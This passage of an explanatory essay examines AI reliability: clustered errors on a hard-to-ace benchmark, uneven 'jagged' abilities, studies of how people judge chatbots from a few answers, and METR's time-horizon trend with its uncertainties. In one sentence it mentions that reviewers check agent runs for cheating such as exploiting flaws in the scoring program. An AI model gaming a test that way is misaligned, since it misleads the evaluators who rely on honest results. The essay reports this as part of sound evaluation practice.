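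On the stricter score, called family pass^4, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Faisal explains that to pass a family, a model must give sixteen correct answers: four tries at each of the family's four prompts. If errors were independent, a model that is right on 97% of tries would pass 0.97^16, or about 61%, of families, and the models did far better than that. Even a model at 98% per try would pass only 72%, while the lowest of the five passed 80.5%. The score's name suggests four correct answers rather than sixteen, and for four the prediction would be 0.97^4, or about 89%. Someone who read the score that way would see 85.8% and wrongly conclude that errors are roughly independent.

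GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. At that rate, about 48 of 2,176 answers (16 for each of 136 families) would be wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, about 41 families would contain at least one. Only about ten did, so the errors must cluster.

An invented model that is right 97% of the time on average shows how much the result depends on where the errors fall.

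| Where the errors fall | Four correct answers in a row to one prompt | All sixteen correct in a family |
|---|---|---|
| On every prompt alike, 3% of the time | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| On 6% of prompts, scattered among families, half the time | 94.4% | 79.3% |
| On 3% of prompts, scattered among families, every time | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| On 6% of families, on all four prompts, half the time | 94.4% | 94.0% |

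The real scores rule out the first row for the leading models. They don't show which of the other patterns is closest, since several mixtures would produce 85.8%. The five models solved every family at least once in four tries, which is evidence against their lacking whole skills. But if a family counts as solved after any one success, a model could still fail a particular variation every time.

Suppose Ruth has a model read sixteen receipts, and it reads 97% of receipts correctly on average. If its errors are independent, she has a 39% chance of at least one mistake in the batch, and every receipt is equally likely to be wrong. If its errors are clustered, most batches will have no mistakes, but errors will recur on the same kind of receipt, perhaps the one with two columns of figures. Clustering is better for her if she learns which kind it is, and worse if most of her clients shop at places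 that issue it.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) warns that a model with 96 to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps because small errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at the 23rd step, but only if errors are independent and go uncorrected. The exam itself gives reason to doubt that errors are independent, and agents that can run tests catch some of their own mistakes in time to fix them.

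Astra was wrong in about 2% of its answers, but it fell short in nearly 8% of families because one wrong answer in sixteen is enough to fail a family. The statement in Faisal's article that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time" is therefore easy to misread as the share of answers that were wrong.

The exam also shows that a single success reveals little about differences between models. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each solved at least 98.5% of the families at least once, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Someone who asked the best and the worst of them one easy question each might well have seen two correct answers. Over a week of regular use, the two models would have felt very different, which may be part of what separates Karpathy's two groups.

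### The jagged frontier

Most of the remaining errors came from pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and Rojas adds that 31% involved a position, direction or path in an image and 23% a miscount of objects. Pictures appeared in 316 of the 544 prompts, so models failed on picture prompts about twice as often as on text prompts, or more. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text, probably because reasoning in words can only work with what the model has already extracted from the image. If the model has mistaken a blue letter for a green one, it can reason at length and still be wrong. More reasoning would probably have corrected the count in "seventeen", but it is a poor way to fix the mistake about the neon sign.

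Researchers call this uneven pattern the *jagged frontier* or, commonly, "jagged intelligence". The boundary of AI ability includes some tasks that people find very hard and excludes some that they find easy. Kelly and colleagues credit the idea to 2023 work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues and to Karpathy, who wrote about it in 2024. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 gave sixteen correct answers in only 73.7% of the exam's families, even though it comes from the company whose AI had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

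The frontier of AI ability looks jagged because we compare it with what people find difficult. Among people, as The Yale Review points out, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones. Someone who can prove theorems can also count mugs, so we rarely check. A model's abilities depend on factors that don't follow the order in which children learn: the text it was trained on, which results a computer could check during training, what its developers thought worth paying for, and how words and images reach it, as with the tokens that hide letters.

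People disagree about how fundamental the unevenness in models' abilities is. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". If so, developers may have to fix weak spots one by one, and new ones will keep turning up. The exam gives this view some support, because 321 suitable questions were easy to find with the models of spring 2026. By November the best models answered nearly all of these questions correctly on a single try. This is a smaller advance than it may appear, since a question qualified after one wrong answer in twenty, and the spring models may have handled most of them well too. The exam can't show whether models' abilities are becoming more even until several generations of models have answered the same questions.

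### Three readings of one mistake

A wrong answer to an easy question has three possible explanations, and they lead to different forecasts. The system may be unable to do the task. It may be able to do the task, but not every time. Or the answer may have come from a weaker system than the user thought.

A screenshot of a mistake looks the same whether the model always fails at the task or rarely does. How much the mistake should change someone's mind depends on how it reached them. Suppose Ruth considers it equally likely that a model always fails at some task and that it succeeds 97% of the time. She tries it once and it fails. This result was certain if the model always fails and had a 3% chance if it usually succeeds, so the odds are now about 33 to 1 that the model can't do the task. If she instead sees the failure in a viral clip, the odds should hardly move, because with enough people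 trying, somebody was almost certain to film a failure in either case.

One correct answer is enough to cast doubt on the claim that a model can't do something, provided that the model could not easily have guessed the answer. Unreliability takes more tries to discover. A model that errs 3% of the time has a better than even chance of answering 22 questions without a mistake, so a person who stops after five correct answers has learned little about how reliable it is. Repeating a question within one conversation does not count as a series of separate tries. The app in Husk's video gave the same total again and again, but each repetition continued a conversation that already contained the wrong number.

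In the "seventeen" case, the OpenAI employee's reply supports the third explanation. The mistake is no reason to lower a forecast of what the best models will do, but it suggests that many people will keep encountering weaker ones, because a free voice mode is meant to give quick, cheap answers. One conversation isn't enough to determine whether GPT-Live-1 was unable to count the letters or only unreliable at it.

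For the neon sign and the mugs, the second explanation fits the leading models best, since they usually succeed but fail repeatedly on certain pictures. A forecaster would want to know how quickly the failures are becoming rarer and whether people can easily catch them in the meantime. A shop that uses a model to count stock from photographs can have a person check every tenth shelf, but a similar check isn't practical for a driver who asks the car which lane to take.

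People most readily choose the first explanation, that the system can't do the task, but it needs the most evidence. The tester needs to see repeated failures in fresh conversations, with the question reworded, on a system whose name and settings are known. Even then, the conclusion holds only for that model at that date. In July 2025, the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems were a very clear example of something AI systems couldn't do.

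## How people judge an AI from a few answers

Most people see a handful of a chatbot's answers and form an expectation about everything else they might ask it. Few check its mistakes by rewording the question in a new conversation. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to form these expectations the human generalization function. The function takes one question and the model's answer to it, and returns the person's new expectation of how the model will do on a different question.

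To measure it, the researchers first ask a person for a belief *b*(*x*), the probability that the model will answer question *x* correctly. They then show the person how the model answered another question, *x*′, and ask for a new belief, *b*(*x* | *x*′). The difference is the effect of that answer:

Δ = *b*(*x* | *x*′) − *b*(*x*)

For Ruth, *x*′ was counting the r's in "strawberry", and *x* might be totaling a page of receipts. If she put the program's chance of succeeding at *x* at 60% before her test and 10% after it, the change is −50 percentage points. Whether that change is reasonable depends on whether models that fail at *x*′ also tend to fail at *x*, which she can't see.

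### How a better model can do worse in use

A benchmark's questions are fixed in advance, so a model that correctly answers every question another model does, and some more, can't score lower. In ordinary use, people choose the questions based on what they think the model can do.

Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user of the first model soon works out its limits and gives it only arithmetic. A user of the second concludes that it can do all of mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question.

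Suppose each user has ten questions of every kind. The first model is asked ten questions and answers all of them correctly. The second is asked thirty and answers twenty correctly, so a third of its answers are wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question. It also gives twice as many right answers, so its user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If the harm and the good are equal, both users benefit equally (20 − 10 = 10).

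Vafa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one model is better than another in this sense, and neither is always right or always wrong, the weaker model will still do better under some way of choosing questions. The proof shows only that such a choice exists, so they ran a survey to find out how people actually generalize.

### What people infer from one answer

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant made 15 pairs of predictions about a language model that the survey did not name. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as mathematics, literature, law and business. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs changed no beliefs, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would, and mostly used those. They collected 18,972 judgments. Because of this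 selection, the full dataset can't show how often one answer changes a belief in ordinary use, and the pilot is the better guide.

The changes that did occur followed a pattern. When BERT compared a pair that had changed beliefs with one that had not, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the model had answered *x*′ correctly was right 60% of the time. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. For random pairs, BERT estimated the chance of a changed belief at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that people who see a model answer a basic question about colour correctly don't revise their view of its ability in chemistry, but may well do so if it answers wrongly.

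So most people who see a model miscount letters would not conclude that it knows nothing about Japanese literature. Ruth's inference from counting letters to keeping accounts is more natural, since both seem to be about numbers.

Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well people's expectations would fit eight real models. A model scores higher when people are confident in its right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones. The doubt counts for more when mistakes do more harm, because people with more to lose need more confidence before they rely on a model.

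| Model | Relies on it above 50% confidence | Above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the two lower thresholds and last at the highest. This is probably because it answers more questions correctly, so people see more correct answers and come to trust it even on questions it gets wrong.

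This reversal is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, a model's score depends almost entirely on its wrong answers, so it is roughly the average doubt people would have had about them. On that reading, people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, only a percentage point or two more than Alpaca's. BERT estimated these beliefs, and the scores come from a sample of 500 question pairs. The scaling of the scores also largely removes the number of mistakes from the comparison. GPT-4 might still have done a cautious user less harm, because it made fewer mistakes than Alpaca.

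Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In the model, a worker divides limited effort among projects done jointly with an AI. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI then makes the joint results worse. A worker who underrates the AI still gains when it improves, but more slowly. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to think that overestimating AI can do more harm than underestimating it.

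### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

A wrong answer about colour is so damaging because people find the question easy. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people judge an AI as a teacher judges a pupil, and assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI too. They call this human projection.

The reasoning works for pupils. A strong pupil might solve an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while a weak pupil might solve them 75% and 25% of the time. A teacher who sees one result from an unknown pupil can compare how likely each kind of pupil was to produce it.

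| Result | Strong pupil | Weak pupil | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy problem | 10% | 25% | Weak, by 2.5 to 1 |
| Fails the hard problem | 50% | 75% | Weak, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Solves the easy problem | 90% | 75% | Strong, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Solves the hard problem | 50% | 25% | Strong, by 2 to 1 |

Easy failures and hard successes therefore reveal the most about a pupil. They need not do so for an AI, which may find other things difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as a weighted average:

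perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Someone with λ = 0 judges the AI on its own terms, and someone with λ = 1 judges it exactly as they would a human.

To test this, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people differed from their difficulty for AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults, who got 67% right, and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which got 82% right. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

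People predicted how well ChatGPT would do from how hard problems are for humans. When 911 participants estimated its chances of solving particular math problems, they gave it about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. They were too optimistic about the easy problems and too pessimistic about the hard ones. Another 222 participants made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and those estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. The participants had not yet seen ChatGPT do any mathematics, so it was sensible to start from human difficulty.

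The researchers then showed each participant one of ChatGPT's answers and asked again about a different, hard problem. As the theory predicts, a success on a hard problem raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

A field experiment found that such reactions also affect what people do. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting chatbot, misunderstood the question and gave a useless answer. Half the parents saw misunderstandings that a person might make, as when someone asks which car seat to buy and is told where to install it. The other half saw stranger ones, comparable to answering the same question with advice about baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.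 Yet 49% of the first group later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second then used the chatbot, or about 15 people and 6 people.

### One ability or several

The pupil comparison also assumes that a single ability produces all the answers. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested how far people believe this of AI. The study's 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or a language model. The researchers chose models about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so differences in the estimates reflected what participants believed about people and machines.

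Participants who never learned the true scores placed the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average and another person only 0.8 points above. The rest saw their partner's real score after every set. They noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its scores on different topics to rise and fall together far more than a person's, although the real scores of both followed nearly the same pattern. Those who had a weak AI as a partner lowered their estimates for all four topics as the results came in, including mathematics and video games, where they had underestimated it at first.

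*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also describes how users' impressions of an AI carry over from one task to another. It attributes this to users forming a general picture of a single AI, and warns that products such as ChatGPT encourage the carryover by offering grammar correction and travel planning in the same window.

These results seem to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most answers didn't change people's beliefs about other questions. The amount of evidence probably explains much of the difference. People ignore a single answer about a sitcom because it is weak evidence of how the AI will do elsewhere, but they treat a score of 4 out of 12 as a measure of its overall ability. If so, people form an overall impression after several answers and apply it too evenly, rather than generalizing wildly from each answer.

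### An experiment in which easy errors did not matter more

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a preregistered prediction that errors on easy tasks would reduce what people would pay to use an AI tool. In the study, 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, from chains of three boxes to branching arrangements of seven. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

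Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, where each success earned $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Within the experiment's margin of error, though, easy errors could have lowered bids by about three cents more than hard ones, which is as much as two additional errors did.

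Bids may also have been an insensitive measure. Someone who expected the tool to perform as it had in the demonstration, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid $0.45 for a tool that succeeded nine times in ten and $0.25 for one that succeeded five times in ten, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids dropped by six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may have held down bids in every group. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, easy errors had a slightly worse effect than hard ones (p = 0.036, one-sided test). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five easy errors also lowered bids more than five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had not predicted that result, so it needs to be replicated.

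The researchers' explanation is that the pattern of errors was easy to learn. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, so they could tell where the tool failed. People rely on a calculator without hesitation because they know what it does, even though it is nothing like a person.

The design suggests another explanation, which is consistent with the theory of projection. The number of errors was the same in both groups, so a tool that failed on simple diagrams must have succeeded on complex ones. In the two-pupil example, failing the easy problem favours the weak pupil by 2.5 to 1, and solving the hard one favours the strong pupil by 2 to 1. Together they favour the weak pupil by 1.25 to 1. Failing the hard problem and solving the easy one favours the weak pupil by 1.5 divided by 1.2, which is also 1.25 to 1. The match is exact because the strong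 pupil's odds of success are three times the weak pupil's on both problems, as in the simplest models of test scoring. A person who fully projected human difficulty onto the tool could therefore have bid the same in both groups.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people who saw an AI fail at something easy saw no successes to offset the failure. The mathematics participants saw one answer each, and the parents saw only useless replies. Most people also hear about AI's mistakes without hearing about its successes. Ruth's nephew sent her the joke about "strawberry", not a list of ten tasks that included the successes.

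### Algorithm aversion

People reacted badly to machine errors before chatbots existed. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants in five studies predicted either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's for the students and 90 to 97% more for the states.

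Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This held even for people who had seen both the model and the human make forecasts, although 83% of them had seen the model beat the human. In the first study, confidence in the model fell from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale after people saw its results. Seeing a person make larger errors reduced confidence in that person in only one of the four studies that tested for this effect.

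High expectations may be part of the reason people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In one study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Similarly, people in the trivia experiment overrated the AI before they had any evidence. Algorithm aversion in this sense is not a general dislike of machines, and Anthis and colleagues point to other studies in which people preferred algorithms to human judgment or trusted automated systems too much. The forecasting results may not fully carry over to chatbots, because the models were simple formulas that could be compared with a person on one task.

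Dietvorst and colleagues also found that participants thought people were better than a formula at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right about a fixed formula, but a chatbot's developer keeps replacing the model behind it. A user who thinks the chatbot's faults are permanent has no reason to try it again.

### Stopping at the first error

People often test a chatbot by asking about a subject they know well, making the questions harder, and stopping when it gets something wrong. The experiments above don't show how many people do this, but its effect on their estimate of the chatbot's ability is easy to work out.

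A test that runs until the first error always ends with an error, however good the system is. Suppose a system errs on a share *q* of questions, independently each time. A person stops at the first error, on question *N*, and takes the error rate to be one in *N*. Averaged over many such people, the estimate is

−*q* ln *q* / (1 − *q*)

Suppose people question an AI system until its first mistake, then estimate its error rate as one divided by the number of questions asked. For a system that errs 3% of the time, these estimates average about 11%, more than three times the true rate. Three people in a hundred see an error on their first question and may decide that the system is always wrong. If the questions get harder as the test goes on, the first mistake at least marks a level of difficulty that the system could not handle, but only for someone who also remembers the questions it got right.

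The same calculation applies to a person who keeps trying until the AI does something astonishing and then stops, so that their most recent memory of it is a success. A system that succeeds 3% of the time will seem, on average, to succeed about 11% of the time.

Stopping early can still be a sensible way to decide whether to use a product. If Ruth can't risk a wrong figure in a tax return, one bad error may be enough reason to stop using it. Her mistake is to treat that decision as a measurement of what AI can do.

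### Why further use may not correct the belief

Once Ruth stops using AI, she gets no more evidence about it. Dreyfuss and Raux show the same effect in a formal model of a firm that assigns tasks to people or to an AI and learns from the results. Using no AI is always a stable outcome in their model, because a firm that assigns the AI nothing never sees a result that could prove its opinion of the AI wrong.

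People who do use AI may also see too little to judge it well. De Véricourt and Gurkan's *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* studies a supervisor who checks a machine's advice on important decisions, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. The supervisor concentrates on getting each case right and does not experiment to find out who is the better judge. In some cases she never learns the truth, since a doctor who skips the biopsy may not find out what it would have shown. The paper shows that she can hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever dismissing it. She can also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better.

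People do learn from clear and frequent feedback, though not completely. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to an AI or a randomly chosen person, and showed them the result of each choice. The AI solved 66% of both the grade-school and the high-school problems, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. Participants then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the AI only the high-school problems.

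When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% gave it every problem. When the same AI was presented as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% gave it every problem. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the "black box" presentation also reduced over-use of the AI but did not lead more people to make the best choice, apparently because many had not realized which problems people find hard.

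In the theory, a person who projects human difficulty completely never settles on the best choice, because they assume an AI that beats people on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones. More than half the participants did, so most people must project only in part, at least after seeing 60 results on problems sorted into two labelled groups. The best choice would solve an average of 14.4 of the 20 final problems, compared with 13.2 for giving the AI every problem and 10.1 for giving it none, so with these success rates, refusing the AI was a much worse mistake than overusing it.

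In the trivia experiment, participants changed their estimates of a partner quickly over the first four to six sets of questions and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, participants with a strong partner still rated an AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person. Participants had exact scores to learn from, which people don't get when they use a chatbot for letters and recipes.

### What may outlast the models in these studies

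Some of these findings describe models that few people would choose today. GPT-4's last place when mistakes had serious consequences, ChatGPT's similar performance on easy and hard school mathematics, and the trivia models' scores all date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models fail on different questions, and only new measurements can show whether people's expectations fit these models better.

The habits of the people in the studies are more likely to last. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems before they had seen it attempt any, so that expectation can't have come from its performance. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a related habit in predictions about preferences. Participants made economic choices, for instance about risk or sharing money, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. In every problem,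 the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices. This can't be correct for everyone, however good the model is, because people with different preferences were predicting the same answer. Participants with more experience of AI predicted no better than the rest.

Experience may matter more for judgments of ability, since people who seldom follow AI reacted most to easy errors in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues. If projection persists, its typical error may shift from expecting too little of AI to expecting too much as models improve. When a model rarely fails easy questions, people see fewer absurd mistakes to overreact to and more successes on problems they find very hard. In the school mathematics experiment, a question's difficulty had about twice as much effect on people's judgments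 after a success as after a failure. Someone who now hears first about the Riemann hypothesis rather than "strawberry" could easily expect too much of an AI that still misreads some pictures of coffee mugs.

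## How capability trends are measured

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires comparing models from different dates on the same tasks. An ordinary benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time, because early models all score near zero and later the best models all score near 100%. When the best models all score near 100%, as they do on FrontierMath Tier 4, researchers call the benchmark saturated.

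METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, gets around this by sorting tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Because the tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours, the same scale can measure both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic, and the agents of 2026.

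### From timed people to a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, all scored by computer and nearly all related to software or AI research. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four file names, takes people three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes them a minute. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes, and making a financial trading simulation run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

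METR pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average. For instance, attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

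The models then try the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers connect each model to a harness, adjust the harness on a separate set of practice tasks, and run the model six times on every task in the suite. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone, because the time the model takes does not affect the result. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Doing many short tasks does not give a model a long horizon, since METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

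The last step before plotting is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original formula as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time *t*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. At *p* = 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon *h* is the time at which α = β log₂ *h*. Putting this back into the formula gives

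*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β log₂(*h* / *t*)))

The chance of success thus depends only on β and on how many doublings separate the model's horizon from the length of the task.

### Why steady growth feels sudden

Suppose β is 0.6 and a person's work consists of eight-hour tasks. The table shows the best available model as its horizon repeatedly doubles.

| 50% time horizon | Chance of completing an 8-hour task |
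|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 3% |
| 15 minutes | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 8% |
| 1 hour | 14% |
| 2 hours | 23% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 65% |
| 32 hours | 77% |
| 64 hours | 86% |

Each row is one doubling of the horizon. The doubling from 7.5 to 15 minutes adds about two percentage points to the success rate, and the one from four to eight hours adds fifteen. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a person who tries the best model once a year could see success rates of 2%, 14%, 55% and 90% in four successive years. Horizons grew by the same factor each year, but the person would probably say that AI was useless for two years and then suddenly worked. The change feels even sharper to people who delegate a task only when success is likely, because they go from never using the model to using it most of the time.

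The slope also determines how much shorter a task must be for the model to be reliable. With β at 0.6, an 80% chance of success requires tasks about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which matches what Kwa and colleagues measured. By the same formula, a 99% chance requires tasks about 200 times shorter, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours would be that reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure is only a calculation, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

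A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks tends to succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and success depended only on task length. Rerunning an agent on a task it has just failed is therefore less likely to help than the pass@*k* formula would suggest.

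### The estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, with every doubling taking up the same height on the vertical axis, so growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to 13 models and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. They noted that growth might have been faster since 2024, but they had few models from that period.

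In January 2026, METR enlarged and repaired its task suite and recalculated the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods, with 95% intervals in the middle row.

| Models released | Original suite, 170 tasks | Revised suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

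The agreement in the top row is limited evidence that the trend is the same under both suites, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their old estimates in both columns. In the middle row, the doubling time is a fifth shorter with the revised suite. The line became steeper because estimates for older models fell, with one version of GPT-4 going from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes most of this to the new mix of tasks. The start date has a stronger effect than the revision. In both columns, the trend is faster the later it starts.

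METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update used new tasks that take people far longer than most of the old ones. It also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on those, according to the same article.

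A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months after March 2025, the best model of November 2026 would have had a horizon of about six hours. The actual rise in those twenty months was from 50 minutes to 27 hours, or one doubling every four months. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, but no plausible difference in tasks would explain the gap between six hours and 27 without some real speed-up.

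### How far the numbers could be wrong

Estimates of any single model's time horizon are uncertain. In January 2026, METR estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Part of the uncertainty comes from the software used to run the tests. When METR switched from its own software to another program, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Both changes were within the margins of error.

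Human times are another weak point. Each task typically had about four human attempts, many of which failed. In the largest group of tasks in the original suite, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR leaves failures out of the average, so if slower people are more likely to give up, the recorded lengths are too short. In the revised suite, 29% of tasks had too few valid successes to use, so METR relied on an expert's estimate.

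*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much these doubts affect the final results. It found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the human times were off by as much as individuals typically differ from each other, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

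An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The November figure could be off by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which puts the true horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. Even a tenfold error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only a year.

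An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task is more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects that more skilled people may have worked on the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. If they did, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than the recorded times, so recent models' measured horizons are too low and the true trend is faster than the published one.

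In other checks, Kwa and colleagues had found that the very short tasks did not create the trend. On tasks that take a minute or more, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period since 2019. The 80% horizons grew at a similar rate to the 50% ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs with human time estimates, horizons grew exponentially and doubled faster, though the estimates may be too low for the easier repairs, which would exaggerate the growth. All of these checks concern software. METR has since found similar growth in several other fields, from very different starting levels, but these results don't show whether horizons hold in real work.

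Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, using a flexible curve shared by all 26 models, and found that difficulty barely increases as tasks lengthen from two minutes to 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve also predicted results better than METR's formula on tasks that were not used to fit it.

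This does not undermine the finding of exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge. The method fits the curves without using release dates, so it does not force the points onto a straight line. But a model whose horizon rose from four minutes to fifteen probably improved less than that increase suggests, and nobody knows whether tasks longer than those in the suite include similar flat stretches, or steep ones.

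### The shortage of long tasks

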